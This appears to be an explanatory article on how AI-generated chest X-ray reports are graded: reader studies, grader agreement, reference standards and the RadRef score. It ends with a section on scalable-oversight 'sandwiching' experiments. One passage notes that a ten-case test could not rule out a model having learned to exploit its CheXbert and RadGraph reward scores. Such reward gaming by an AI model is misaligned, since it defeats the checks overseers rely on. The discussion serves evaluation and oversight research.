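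The team inserted the graders' corrections into the AI drafts, and other radiologists compared the corrected drafts with the archived reports. Among the Indian drafts that needed correcting, the share that at least one of two graders found as good as the archived report or better rose from 63% to 80%. Among the US drafts, it rose from 54% to 66%. Some corrections made the drafts read worse, as when a grader replaced a whole sentence with the word "Cardiomegaly".

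### At least one reader, or both

In the preprint's main result, at least one of the two graders preferred the AI report, or called the reports equivalent, in more than 60% of cases from each country. This is a lenient criterion. The share of cases in which both graders did so is much lower, and simple arithmetic gives a limit for it.

Let a be the share of cases in which both graders accept the AI report (by preferring it or calling the two equivalent) and b the share in which exactly one does. "At least one" is then a + b, and "both" is a. The average acceptance rate over individual ratings is (2a + b)/2, so

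at least one + both = 2 × average

For the US cases, each grader accepted the AI report 43% of the time on average. If at least one of the two graders accepted it in more than 60% of cases, both accepted it in fewer than 2 × 43 − 60 = 26%. A study could therefore report the same ratings as an acceptance rate of "over 60%" or "under 26%", depending on whether it counts reports accepted by at least one grader or only those accepted by both.

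Graders agreed more often on normal cases than on abnormal ones. Both graders accepted the AI report in 77% of the normal Indian cases, and both preferred the archived report in 38% of the abnormal US cases.

The choice of rule matters even more with larger panels. Suppose each grader accepts 40% of a model's reports, and one grader's choices are unrelated to another's:

| Rule | AI reports that pass |
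|---|---|
| At least one of two | 64% |
| Both of two | 16% |
| At least one of five | 92% |
| Three or more of five | 32% |
| All five | 1% |

Real graders agree to some extent, which brings these figures closer together, but a reader still can't compare two studies without knowing the rule each one used.

Counting "equivalent" as a success for the AI raises its figures further. If two reports were equally good and graders chose at random among "AI", "human" and "equivalent", each grader would accept the AI report two-thirds of the time, and at least one of two graders would accept it in 1 − (1/3)² = 89% of cases. The archived report would pass equally often. A result a little above 60%, well below 89%, suggests that the graders usually thought the archived report was better.

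In the journal version, Tanno and colleagues report that half or more of the panel accepted the AI report in 56.1% of the US cases and 77.7% of the Indian ones, rising to 94% for cases with no relevant abnormality. This rule is stricter than "at least one" if the panel has more than two members, but an evenly split panel still counts in the AI's favor.

### Three reviewers and few shared corrections

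*A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (November 2025) comes from Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic. Its model, MAIRA-X, compares each X-ray with the previous one and describes lines and tubes, such as catheters, breathing tubes and chest drains. Doctors need to know quickly if one is in the wrong place.

Nine Mayo radiologists reviewed 600 studies. Half of the studies matched the mix of patients expected in practice, and the other half had at least one line or tube each. Two senior radiologists and one resident reviewed each report. They could see the earlier X-ray but didn't know whether a human or AI wrote the report. They could change or delete a sentence or add a missing one, and they rated each error as critical or minor. The team told them to ignore style. After dropping 39 studies with incomplete reviews, the team had 1,683 reviews of the human reports and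 1,683 of the AI reports.

| | Archived | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable without changes | 84.6% | 79.3% |
| At least one faulty sentence | 11.0% | 12.3% |
| At least one omission | 8.0% | 12.7% |
| Critical error | 3.0% | 4.6% |
| Critical error after consensus | 1.2% | 3.1% |

The AI reports had nearly as few faulty sentences as the archived ones, and omissions account for most of the difference.

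The reviewers seldom agreed on what to correct. Only 14.6% of the corrections to archived reports, and 20.0% of those to AI reports, came from more than one of the three reviewers. These figures overstate agreement, because the team counted any two changes to the same sentence as agreement, and any two additions to the same report. In one case, two reviewers added different missing findings.

There are two ways to explain a correction that only one reviewer makes. The other two may have missed a real error, or the one may have objected to something harmless. Suppose that every correction was right, and that each reviewer independently notices a share d of the errors. Of the errors that anyone notices, the share that two or more reviewers notice is

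(3d²(1 − d) + d³) / (1 − (1 − d)³)

This equals 20% when d is about 0.19. Each reviewer would then miss about four-fifths of the errors in the AI reports, and all three together would miss about half. Mayo's radiologists are presumably better than that, so many of the corrections must reflect personal judgment.

For critical errors, the consensus analysis helps separate the two explanations. The three most senior radiologists looked again at every case in which anyone had flagged a critical error and decided by majority whether it was one. They upheld about two-thirds of the critical ratings for AI reports (3.1/4.6), but only 40% for archived reports (1.2/3.0). Many of the flagged errors in AI reports were therefore real, and other reviewers had probably overlooked some of them. People may also accept an error more readily once someone has pointed it out, as Duggan and colleagues' readers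 did with fractures.

The consensus analysis lowered the critical error rate for both kinds of report, but proportionally more for archived reports. AI reports had critical errors about 1.5 times as often as archived reports before the analysis and about 2.6 times as often after it. The gap hardly changed, going from 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points. A hospital concerned with total harm would care more about the gap, while the ratio is more relevant to whether the model reads as well as a radiologist. The ratio is imprecise, because the archived reports' 1.2% rate after the analysis represents only about 20 of 1,683 reviews.

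The rates would have been higher under a looser rule that counted a report if any one of its three reviewers found a critical error. The 4.6% is an average over individual reviews, so the rate for AI reports could have been as high as 13.8%, if no two reviewers flagged the same report. For archived reports, the maximum would be 9.0%.

In the consensus analysis, the senior radiologists looked only at cases that at least one of the three original reviewers had flagged as critical, so they couldn't add an error that all three had missed or thought minor. One of the senior radiologists had also been among the original reviewers of each case, so the second review wasn't fully independent.

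### How reliable a single grade is

Schwartz and colleagues ran a smaller study to test their score, RadRef, on AI reports. Two board-certified radiologists graded 200 reports on 100 MIMIC-CXR studies. Half were the archived reports, and the other half came from two AI models, MAIRA-2 and LLaVA-Rad. The radiologists saw each X-ray with its two reports side by side, unlabeled and in random order, and counted false findings and omissions in each report separately.

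For each X-ray, the team checked whether the two readers agreed on which report had more omissions. Their agreement, measured by tau-b, was 0.386 (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.55). Without ties, this would mean the readers picked the same report about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

The readers agreed even less on the total number of errors. The intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in the counts that comes from real differences between reports, was 0.21 for a single reader. Averaging the two readers raised it to 0.35. By the same formula, reaching 0.8 would take

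k = 0.8 × (1 − 0.21) / (0.21 × (1 − 0.8)) ≈ 15

readers for each report. The estimate is rough, since the confidence interval for the single-reader figure runs from 0.10 to 0.33, which corresponds to anything from 36 readers down to eight. No blind study of AI drafts comes close to 15 readers per report. Comparing two models is easier than grading one report, because much of the noise cancels out over hundreds of cases. But a hospital that wanted to know whether one particular draft was good couldn't rely on one radiologist's error count.

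CRIMSON, an automatic score, sometimes predicted one reader's judgments better than the other reader did. When one reader counted more false findings in one AI report than in another, the second reader's counts put the two reports in the same order 58–71% of the time. CRIMSON matched the order about 76% of the time for both readers, although it was computed without the X-ray.

### A trial in three Chinese hospitals

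*A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* (May 2026) goes further than most reader studies by testing its model, Janus-Pro-CXR, on new patients during ordinary work. The team randomly assigned 20 junior radiologists to write reports with or without an AI draft. For each of 296 patients, one radiologist from each group wrote a report, and a senior radiologist revised the reports before the hospital released one. Five experienced radiologists graded the juniors' unrevised reports.

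With the AI draft, juniors took 121 seconds per report instead of 148, and the average quality score of their reports rose from 4.12 to 4.36 out of 5. The published confidence interval for this improvement, 0.22 to 0.28, is narrower than a sample of 296 patients could plausibly produce, probably because the analysis treated the five graders' scores for one patient as separate observations. The improvement may well be real, but it is less certain than the interval suggests.

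The preference test didn't allow ties, and a report won if at least three of the five graders chose it. AI-assisted reports won 54.3% of the time against reports by unassisted juniors, but with 296 patients, a result that far above 50% could easily happen by chance. Unedited AI drafts won only 30.4% of the time. In an earlier test on 300 archived cases, where a senior radiologist had approved the competing reports, the AI drafts won 15.3% of the time.

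Junior radiologists with AI drafts also diagnosed pneumonia in 52.4% of patients, compared with 36.1% for those without, or about 48 more diagnoses among the same 296 people. The research team suggests that the drafts gave juniors the confidence to turn a "possible" diagnosis into a definite one. We don't know whether that was good for the patients, because the trial had no CT scans or later diagnoses to check against. In Chan and colleagues' study of US veterans, the radiologists who diagnosed more pneumonia also missed more of it, so a higher rate isn't evidence of better reading. The graders' preference for AI-assisted reports doesn't show that the extra diagnoses were correct either, since they were judging from the same X-rays.

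### Different scans and different rivals

Specialized chest X-ray models come closest to radiologists. The systematic review *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* describes a large study in which graders accepted AI reports in 70.5% of 8,580 ratings and radiologists' reports in 73.3%. They noted missing findings in 18.5% and 17.8% of ratings, respectively. Many ratings were repeat judgments of the same case, so the effective sample is smaller than the number of ratings.

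The gap is wider for some other examinations. In *Can AI write reports like a radiologist?*, a board-certified radiologist graded reports on MRI scans of the lower spine and gave the impressions a median score of 2 in the AI reports and 4 in the radiologists' reports. Two residents also preferred the human reports. In *A multiview video–text model detects obstructive coronary stenosis*, graders rated 76% of AI reports and 88% of human reports on X-ray videos of the heart's arteries as usable. Invented findings were about equally common in the AI reports (17%) and the human reports (14%). Nearly all the AI reports that graders rejected had missed a serious narrowing in a major artery.

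Flamingo-CXR and MAIRA-X also tended to leave out findings. If graders overlook some of the same subtle findings as the model, blind studies will underestimate how many findings AI drafts leave out.

The result also depends on which radiologists the AI is compared with. 2 Minute Medicine summarizes an early study in which six emergency doctors graded reports on 500 chest X-rays. They gave the AI an average of 3.22, the hospital's own radiologists 3.34, and an outside teleradiology service 2.74. A hospital might reasonably see the AI as an improvement if it sends its night-time X-rays to such a service, but perhaps not if it has its own radiologists on duty.

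Some blind studies are too small to show much. Baba and colleagues trained a model using CheXbert and RadGraph F1 as part of the reward, then had six physicians compare its reports with archived ones. The physicians slightly preferred the AI reports, which the team took as a sign that the model hadn't simply learned to exploit the scores. But the test covered only ten X-rays, far too few to rule that out.

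### What graders don't know, and what they can guess

Graders often have less information than the radiologist whose report they are grading. The Flamingo-CXR graders in the preprint saw a single front view and no earlier X-rays. If the archived report said that a shadow had grown since the last X-ray, they couldn't check this, and the team's category of "incorrect finding" included such statements. The graders may therefore have marked down archived reports for using information that they themselves lacked.

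Schwartz and colleagues avoided this problem by telling their readers to ignore comparisons with earlier films. The Chinese trial's main group included only patients without earlier chest X-rays. Both solutions treat the two reports fairly, but they leave out comparing new films with old ones, which is a large part of a radiologist's job. In the Mayo Clinic's collection, 70% of studies had an earlier X-ray. Mayo's reviewers did see earlier films, though apparently not the patient's history.

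Blinding also fails if graders can recognize the AI's style, and their opinion of AI could then raise or lower the grades they give. The DeepSeek team asked its graders to tell AI reports from published ones. The graders had trouble with Janus-Pro-CXR, which had trained on Chinese hospital reports, but easily spotted ChatGPT 4o and the original Janus-Pro. Sometimes length alone would be enough to identify an AI report. *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation*, an emergency department study, found that the radiologists' reports had a median of five words, while the medians for the AI systems ranged from 10 to 275.

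At Mayo, the human and AI reports probably looked more alike, because GPT-4o had cleaned up the archived reports and the team had replaced very short normal ones with a standard three-sentence text. This helps with blinding, but the reviewers were probably grading edited versions of what the radiologists had written, and the editing could have added or removed errors.

Graders also tend to judge reports by the customs of their own hospitals. In the Flamingo-CXR preprint, radiologists in India graded reports from Boston and may have marked some differences in custom as errors. Mayo used only reviewers from the campus where it planned to introduce MAIRA-X. They knew the local conventions, so their grades are a better guide to how the drafts would do there. But they were grading their own department's reports, and may not have noticed a missing finding if its radiologists customarily leave it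 out.

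## Grading without a single correct report

If one radiologist's report is too unreliable to grade against, the obvious remedy is to combine the opinions of several radiologists. Researchers can also wait for later evidence, build the disagreement into the score, or have an AI model look at the image. Each method relies on assumptions that fail for some patients.

### Majority vote

A majority vote works well if each radiologist is right more often than not and they make mistakes independently, because the others outvote most individual mistakes. For *Ran Score* (2026), six chest radiologists labeled 450 reports for 21 items, and each label needed at least four votes. The team excluded uncertain cases, so these labels can't show how well a program handles them.

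Duggan and colleagues tested whether two separate panels of three radiologists would reach the same verdict on the same X-rays. They compared several ways of combining the opinions within each panel. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha between two individual radiologists or between the two panels. "Any reader" counts a finding as present if at least one of the three radiologists marked it.

| Finding | Individuals | Majority vote | Any reader | After discussion |
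|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Airspace opacity | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Edema | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

The two panels' majority votes agreed with each other better than individuals did for every finding. The panels still often disagreed about edema and nodules, so whether an AI draft was correct could depend on which panel's vote was used.

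Majority voting works poorly for findings that are easy to overlook. Suppose each of three radiologists independently notices a subtle fracture 40% of the time. A majority will notice it 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 35% of the time, which is less often than one radiologist alone. At least one of them will notice it 1 − 0.6³ = 78% of the time, but accepting a finding from any one radiologist also increases false alarms. If each radiologist wrongly reports a fracture on 5% of healthy films, at least one of the three will do so on 1 − 0.95³ = 14% of them.

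A reader's score also depends on which other readers set the reference. When van Assen and colleagues compared each of their six chest radiologists with the median of the other five, one experienced radiologist had a sensitivity of 0.41 for severe COVID-19 pneumonia, a result that would make an AI model look incompetent.

### Discussion

Duggan and colleagues then had each panel discuss its disagreements online. In each round, the three radiologists took turns in random order, relabeling the film and leaving comments. They didn't know who the others were, which made it harder for a senior or forceful colleague to dominate. The panels settled 88% of disagreements within two rounds.

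Discussion relies on the radiologist with the better evidence persuading the others. This is plausible for a fracture, which one reader can point out to the rest. Discussion also helped with edema, but agreement about nodules fell slightly because one panel hedged more than the other. In one case of suspected pneumothorax, the two panels reached opposite conclusions after discussion.

A panel can also agree on a threshold that another panel would reject. After discussion, the second panel marked between 25 and 66 more films as positive than the first for every finding except fractures. Without CT scans, the team couldn't tell which panel was closer to the truth.

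Some studies bring in another expert to break a tie. In *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that this expert's answer should count as one more opinion, since a different expert might have decided the other way.

### Several reference reports

Panels usually vote on a short checklist, but a full report has too many possible statements to vote on. A grader could instead collect reports from several radiologists and compare the AI-written report with all of them, assuming each is acceptable.

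The best evidence on this comes from summaries of ordinary documents. *References Matter* (2025) used three collections in which several people had summarized the same text. The human summaries averaged only 25 to 29 out of 100 when scored against each other with ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap. Rankings of summarizing programs by word overlap with a single human summary depended heavily on who wrote that summary. Scores that compare meaning were more stable, and agreement with human judges tended to rise with more reference summaries.

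More references don't always help. In *SQuALITY* (2022), a study of summaries of long documents, the number of references made little difference to how well scores agreed with human judges. A summary's best score against any reference was close to its average across references, so using the best score gained little.

The grader also has to decide how to combine the comparisons. Suppose four radiologists report a nodule and a fifth calls the chest clear. If the grader counts only the closest match, a draft that misses the nodule can get full marks by resembling the fifth report. If the grader averages the matches, that draft scores badly, but a correct draft loses marks whenever its wording differs from someone's. It would probably be best to accept any radiologist's wording and treat each disputed finding separately.

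Jeong and colleagues rewrote one report several times, which varies the wording but adds no second opinion about the image. Second opinions can differ greatly. No finding appeared in all ten MRI reports on the woman with back pain, so a grader who kept only unanimous findings would have had nothing to grade.

### CT scans, biopsies and outcomes

A later CT scan, biopsy or operation can show that every radiologist who read the X-ray was wrong. Using one as the reference standard assumes that the test is accurate, that the disease was already there when the patient had the X-ray, and that the patients who had the later test resemble those who didn't.

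The last assumption often fails, because the first report helps decide who has further tests. Suppose 100 patients have a lung tumor. The radiologist reports 70 of the tumors, and all 70 patients have a CT scan. Of the 30 patients whose tumors the radiologist missed, only six have a scan during the study, which reveals the tumor. An AI model also detects 70 tumors, 50 that the radiologist reported and 20 that the radiologist missed. Four of those 20 are among the six that a scan revealed.

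| | Tumors | Found by radiologist | Found by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 100 | 70 (70%) | 70 (70%) |
| Patients with a CT scan | 76 | 70 (92%) | 54 (71%) |

The AI and the radiologist are equally good, but the radiologist looks far better among patients with a scan because the data leave out the other 24 tumors. The AI found 16 of those.

Later evidence is often missing for patients who have a reassuring report and no further symptoms, are too frail for a biopsy, or die or move to another hospital before anyone investigates. It is also often missing for patients who recover on treatment without a firm diagnosis, as many people with suspected pneumonia do. A study limited to patients with a biopsy will contain a lot of obvious disease and few of the faint, doubtful shadows that radiologists disagree about.

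A later test may also check only part of the report. Omoumi and Obuchowski (2021), in *How to show that a new imaging method can replace a standard*, give the example of a worn spine. Most patients never have surgery, and when they do, the surgeon usually can't assess the bone marrow, which an MRI report describes. Later evidence is therefore most useful for checking particular findings, such as a suspected cancer, and is rarely enough to grade a whole report.

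### Three votes to two

Suppose five radiologists read an X-ray, and three say that pneumonia is present while two say that it is absent. Grading by majority vote gives a report that says "present" a score of 1 and a report that says "absent" a score of 0. Expected agreement scores each answer by the share of radiologists who chose it, so "present" gets 3/5, or 0.6, and "absent" gets 0.4. The 0.6 is the probability that the report agrees with a radiologist picked at random from the five, not the probability that the patient has pneumonia.

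Elangovan and colleagues use the same number to predict how well another radiologist would do. A radiologist who sides with the majority 60% of the time has an expected accuracy of 0.6 against a majority vote. Over 100 films, that radiologist would be expected to score 60, compared with 50 for someone tossing a coin, and would have about a 1 in 60,000 chance of scoring 80 or more.

They tested the prediction on 500 X-rays from CheXpert that five radiologists had voted on and three others had read. The three averaged 63% accuracy when the five split 3–2 and 95% when the five were unanimous. The table shows how accurately those three radiologists and Google's older model Gemini 3 spotted support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers.

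| Vote | Films | Radiologists | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–2 | 50 | 67% | 62% |
| 4–1 | 105 | 90% | 77% |
| 5–0 | 345 | 98% | 72% |

Gemini 3 looked almost as good as the radiologists when the panel was split, but on unanimous films it was wrong more than a quarter of the time. Elangovan and colleagues therefore recommend publishing results separately for each level of agreement, which requires large samples. For example, they report that on unanimous films Gemini 3 had an F1 of 0.35 for enlarged hearts and the radiologists had 0.70, but only about six of those 162 films showed an enlarged heart.

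Expected agreement is fairer than majority vote to a draft that sides with the minority, but scores on split films still barely separate a competent reader from one who guesses. With a 3–2 split, the best possible score is 0.6, for siding with the majority. A radiologist who says "present" 60% of the time would average 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, while guessing would average 0.5. Unanimous films are better for detecting incompetence, but doctors least need a second opinion on those films.

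### Doubt about the vote and doubt about the image

Five votes are a small sample. If 80% of all radiologists would say "present", five picked at random would still split 3–2 in favor about one time in five. *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023) calls this kind of doubt annotation uncertainty. It comes from the labeling, for example from careless readers or too few of them, and better labeling reduces it. The paper distinguishes it from inherent uncertainty, which remains however many experts look because the image doesn't contain enough information.

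The method works out which splits of expert opinion are plausible given the votes, then calculates how often the AI's answer would be the most common one across those splits. For a yes-or-no finding, a simple version treats every split as equally likely before the votes come in. If *a* radiologists vote "present" and *b* vote "absent", the share of all radiologists who would say "present" follows a Beta(*a* + 1, *b* + 1) distribution. The last column gives the probability that this share is above half.

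| Vote | Majority vote | Expected agreement | Probability that most radiologists would say "present" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–2 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| 4–1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 5–0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 30–20 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.92 |

Asking 50 radiologists leaves much less doubt about which side has the majority, but the X-ray is as ambiguous as before, so expected agreement stays at 0.6. A careful study would report both the certainty about the majority and the expected agreement.

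The method also has a setting for how much to trust the experts. In this simple version, counting every vote ten times would turn a 3–2 vote into 30–20 and raise the score for "present" from 0.66 to 0.92. Stutz and colleagues couldn't determine the right setting from the votes, so they report results for a range of settings.

The method was applied to photographs of skin problems, with 419 possible conditions. Several dermatologists had ranked the most likely conditions for each case. In one case, the top candidates were hemangioma, a usually harmless growth of blood vessels, and melanoma, a dangerous cancer. One AI model included hemangioma but not melanoma in its three guesses, while another included both. If the reference standard were only "hemangioma", both models would get full marks. Under one version of the method, the first scored 0.7 and the second scored 1.

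In at least a quarter of cases, there was substantial doubt about which condition should come first. A model's overall accuracy could vary by up to four percentage points depending on which plausible set of answers the team used. Two dermatologists who reviewed some of the most uncertain cases blamed little of the disagreement on mistakes and most of it on missing information or inconclusive photographs, which more votes wouldn't have resolved.

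### Dawid and Skene's model of reliability

Stutz and colleagues use one level of trust for all the experts. An older method, published by the statisticians Dawid and Skene in 1979, estimates each expert's reliability from the votes. For a yes-or-no finding, it estimates how often each radiologist reports the finding when it is present and how often they report it when it is absent.

The program starts with a rough guess at the answers, such as the majority vote, and estimates each radiologist's rates against it. It uses those rates to recalculate the probability of disease on every film, giving more weight to the more reliable radiologists. Then it estimates the rates again from the new probabilities and repeats the two steps until the numbers stop changing.

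Suppose 20% of patients have pneumonia, so the odds before anyone votes are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. If all five radiologists report 80% of real pneumonias and raise false alarms on 10% of healthy patients, a 3–2 vote changes the odds to

0.25 × (0.8/0.1)³ × (0.2/0.9)² = 6.3

which is a probability of 86%. Now suppose all five report 90% of real pneumonias, but the three who voted "present" raise false alarms on 30% of healthy patients and the two who voted "absent" do so on only 5%. The odds become

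0.25 × (0.9/0.3)³ × (0.1/0.95)² = 0.075

which is a probability of 7%. The vote is the same, but the majority is now probably wrong.

The method needs radiologists who have read many of the same X-rays, so it can't use an archive with one report per X-ray. It also assumes that radiologists make mistakes independently of one another, both among patients who have the disease and among those who don't. Tumors behind the heart break that assumption because they are hard for everyone to see. If four of five radiologists regularly miss such tumors and the fifth reports them, the program may overestimate the fifth's false-alarm rate and give less weight to the best reader on the panel.

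### Replacing a radiologist with the AI

The interchangeability test doesn't require a correct answer. Omoumi and Obuchowski recommend it for checking whether a new type of scan can replace an old one when there is no reference standard. To apply it to AI, researchers measure how often two radiologists agree, then replace one of them with the AI and see whether disagreement rises. The result is the individual equivalence index:

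index = agreement between radiologists − agreement between AI and radiologists

If two radiologists agree on 80% of films and the AI agrees with a radiologist on 78%, the index is 2 percentage points. The researchers should decide beforehand the largest index they would tolerate, say 5 points, and the AI passes if the index's whole confidence interval is below that limit. Zanchi, Richard and colleagues (2020), in *MRI of non-specific low back pain and/or lumbar radiculopathy*, calculated the interval for two MRI protocols by repeating the analysis on 1,000 random resamples of their patients. *Artificial intelligence fully automated analysis of handheld echocardiography in real‐world patients* used a related measure for AI readings of heart function.

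The test is easy to pass on films that divide radiologists. *Design and Analysis Methods for Trials with AI-Based Diagnostic Devices* gives formulas that average agreement over all pairs of readers. If three of five radiologists call a finding present and two call it absent, only four of the ten pairs agree, or 40%. An AI report of "present" agrees with 60% of the radiologists, and a report of "absent" agrees with 40%. Either answer passes, so a study full of such films would show very little about the AI.

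Some published comparisons are weaker than a proper interchangeability test. In the rectal cancer study *Artificial intelligence for evaluation of magnetic resonance imaging-detected extramural vascular invasion*, agreement between the AI and senior radiologists did not differ significantly from agreement between senior and mid-level radiologists (p = 0.074). But a real difference can fail to reach significance in a small study, so an interchangeability test needs a limit, set in advance, on how large a difference is acceptable. *Evaluating Generative AI as an Educational Tool for Radiology Resident Report Drafting* (2025) found that agreement on report errors barely changed when GPT-4o joined a panel of human readers. One added reader has only a limited effect on a panel's overall agreement, so replacing a radiologist with GPT-4o would have been a harder test.

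Radiologists also need to work without seeing the AI's answers. *Evaluating the impact of an explainable machine learning system* (2023) reports that a chest X-ray system agreed with radiologists slightly more than they agreed with one another. But the radiologists in the study revised their readings after seeing the system's output, and their agreement with it rose.

An overall agreement rate can also stay the same while many individual judgments change. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (2026) compared the same AI output with readers' answers under two labeling conditions. In 19.6% of the paired judgments, the reader agreed with the AI under one condition and disagreed under the other, but the changes in each direction almost exactly canceled out, so agreement was 54.7% under both conditions.

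### Why interchangeable doesn't mean accurate

An AI that makes the same mistakes as radiologists will agree with them. *Grayscale ultrasound radiomics for characterizing subpleural pulmonary lesions* compared an AI model with the consensus of six radiologists on 331 cases:

| | Radiologists right | Radiologists wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 223 | 27 |
| Model wrong | 41 | 40 |

The model was right in 250 cases, or 76%. If there were only two possible answers, the model and the radiologists agreed whenever both were right or both were wrong, which happened in 263 cases, or 79%. Grading the model against the radiologists would therefore have overstated its accuracy. Both were wrong in 40 cases, compared with about 16 expected if their mistakes had been unrelated.

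An AI can also fail the test because it is better than radiologists. If it detected tumors like the one on Tracey's first X-ray, it would disagree with every radiologist who missed them. Interchangeability is a reasonable check that an AI won't surprise the doctors who use it, but only outside evidence can show whether either the AI or the radiologists are right.

For free-text reports, researchers would first have to define when two reports agree, which brings back the problems of automatic scores. Omoumi and Obuchowski also warn that a replacement must be interchangeable for every type of information the original provides. A draft that matches radiologists on pneumonia could still be much worse at describing a breathing tube's position.

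### RadRef's beliefs about the image

RadRef, from Schwartz and colleagues, needs no reference report. It uses a vision-language model, an AI model that accepts both images and text, to estimate which of 69 findings the X-ray shows. The main version asks Google's MedGemma-27B whether each finding is present and, separately, whether the chest is free of it. If the model gives "yes" a probability of p for the first question and a for the second, the estimate for that finding is (p + 1 − a)/2. A model that answers yes to every question therefore gets estimates near 0.5.

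A second model, RadVLM-7B, writes five descriptions of the X-ray without being prompted about particular findings. If the share of descriptions that mention a finding is higher than the belief, that share replaces the belief. GPT-4o-mini then classifies each finding as asserted, denied or unmentioned in the candidate report.

The rule for each finding comes from the Brier score, which measures the squared error of a probability forecast. RadRef treats an assertion as a forecast of 1, a denial as a forecast of 0 and silence as a forecast of 0.5. If the belief is I, a forecast of q has an expected squared error of I(1 − q)² + (1 − I)q². Silence always has an error of 0.25, and a statement's score is how much it improves on that:

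- asserting the finding scores I − 0.75
- denying it scores 0.25 − I
- silence scores 0

| Belief | Assert | Deny | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −0.65 | +0.15 | 0 |
| 0.60 | −0.15 | −0.35 | 0 |
| 0.80 | +0.05 | −0.55 | 0 |
| 0.95 | +0.20 | −0.70 | 0 |

At a belief of 0.6, a report loses marks whether it asserts or denies the finding, so it scores best by leaving the finding out. Omitting a finding carries no penalty, but at a belief of 0.95 the report misses the 0.20 it could have earned by asserting it.

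RadRef then weights each finding by its relevance to the indication and by the image model's certainty. If none of the five descriptions mentions the finding, the −0.15 for asserting it at a belief of 0.6 shrinks to about −0.01, even for a finding of the highest relevance. The +0.20 at a belief of 0.95 shrinks only to about +0.12. The program then adds up the results and divides by the highest possible total for that X-ray, calculated before the last reduction for uncertainty, so disputed findings have little effect on the total.

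To check that RadRef responds to the image, Schwartz and colleagues also scored reports against other patients' X-rays, and its agreement with radiologists fell clearly. With the matching X-rays, RadRef ranked reports about as well as some of the leading scores that use a reference report. But it ignores side, severity and change over time, so it can't detect when a report places an effusion on the wrong side.

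### Should silence win?

There is a case for not penalizing a report that omits a finding when the grader isn't sure the finding is present. The grader has little basis for rewarding a report that asserts or denies it, and penalizing the omission would push models to take a position on every faint shadow.

But doctors read silence as closer to a denial than to a 50% chance. If a report doesn't mention a pneumothorax, most doctors will assume there isn't one. And a patient with a 60% chance of pneumonia needs a report that mentions it. RadRef's rule weighs misses and false alarms equally and gives an assertion no credit unless the belief is above 75%, far higher than the roughly 13% at which the average radiologist in Chan and colleagues' study diagnosed pneumonia.

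The problem is worst when the doctor has asked about that finding. RadRef's relevance weight can't help, because multiplying a score of 0 by any weight gives 0. A better rule might treat silence about the doctor's question as a denial, or at least as an incomplete answer.

When the probability of pneumonia is 60%, a radiologist would naturally write "possible pneumonia". RadRef counts that hedge as a full assertion and scores it −0.15, the same as a flat statement that the patient has pneumonia. If RadRef treated the hedge as a forecast of 0.6, the expected squared error would be 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24, and the score would be +0.01, slightly better than silence. A hedge can still earn credit if the image model gives the finding a high probability. In one of Schwartz and colleagues' examples, the radiologist raised only a concern about an effusion. RadRef counted the effusion as present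 and gave the statement a small positive score because the belief was 0.80.

Panels have the same difficulty, whether they count hedged findings as "present", as Duggan and colleagues did, or leave uncertain cases out, as *Ran Score* did. Converting hedges into probabilities would represent the uncertainty more faithfully, but radiologists differ in what they mean by "possible" or "concerning for". A hospital could ask its own radiologists what they mean by each phrase before converting it.

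### When the grader shares the candidate's mistakes

RadRef avoids errors in the reference report but is still vulnerable to errors in its image model. Suppose the candidate report describes a pneumothorax that isn't there, and the image model wrongly gives it a belief of 0.9. The false finding scores 0.9 − 0.75 = +0.15, while a report that correctly denied it would score −0.65. The two are most likely to share an error like this when the same model, or a closely related one, wrote the candidate report.

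Schwartz and colleagues show that a weak grader can badly damage RadRef's rankings. They replaced MedGemma-27B with a smaller version, MedGemma-4B. For findings that the candidate reports asserted and the reference reports denied, the larger model's average belief was 0.302 and the smaller model's was 0.746. An assertion would score about −0.45 at the first belief and almost 0 at the second, so the smaller model barely penalized most false findings. With it as the grader, RadRef's rankings had a slight negative correlation with the radiologists' (tau-b of −0.10).

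The larger model also makes confident mistakes. Its confident false-negative rate was 17.5% when judged against radiologists' reports, with "confident" defined as a belief of at least 0.75 or at most 0.25. Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge that those reports aren't an independent check of the image model, and that some of the test material may have been in the models' training data.

A hospital could lower the risk by choosing a grader and a report-writing model from different developers, and by checking some of the grader's confident verdicts against CT scans. But image models for radiology often learn from radiologists' reports, so models from different developers might still make the same mistakes.

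## What scalable oversight experiments assume about expert judgment

Researchers who test methods for supervising AI usually choose tasks that have an answer key, such as exam questions or programs that can be checked with a set of tests. The key shows whether the supervision worked. Most radiology reports have no key, and neither does much of the other work that people will want to supervise, such as research plans and safety assessments, so experts have to give the final verdict.

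### Sandwiching

Bowman and colleagues propose experiments in which non-experts work with a model and experts judge the result at the end. Cotra named this design sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between those of the two groups. If the experts find that the non-experts were wrong to trust the results, the researchers change the method and try again. They hope to find a method that works the first time on new tasks, because no expert will be able to check a model that is better than all of them.

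In the 2022 experiment, five people worked on each of two tasks, answering 100 multiple-choice questions with a chat model's help and another 100 without it. One task used exam questions from the MMLU collection. The other, QuALITY, asked about stories of about 5,000 words, which participants had only five minutes to read.

| Accuracy | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
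| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

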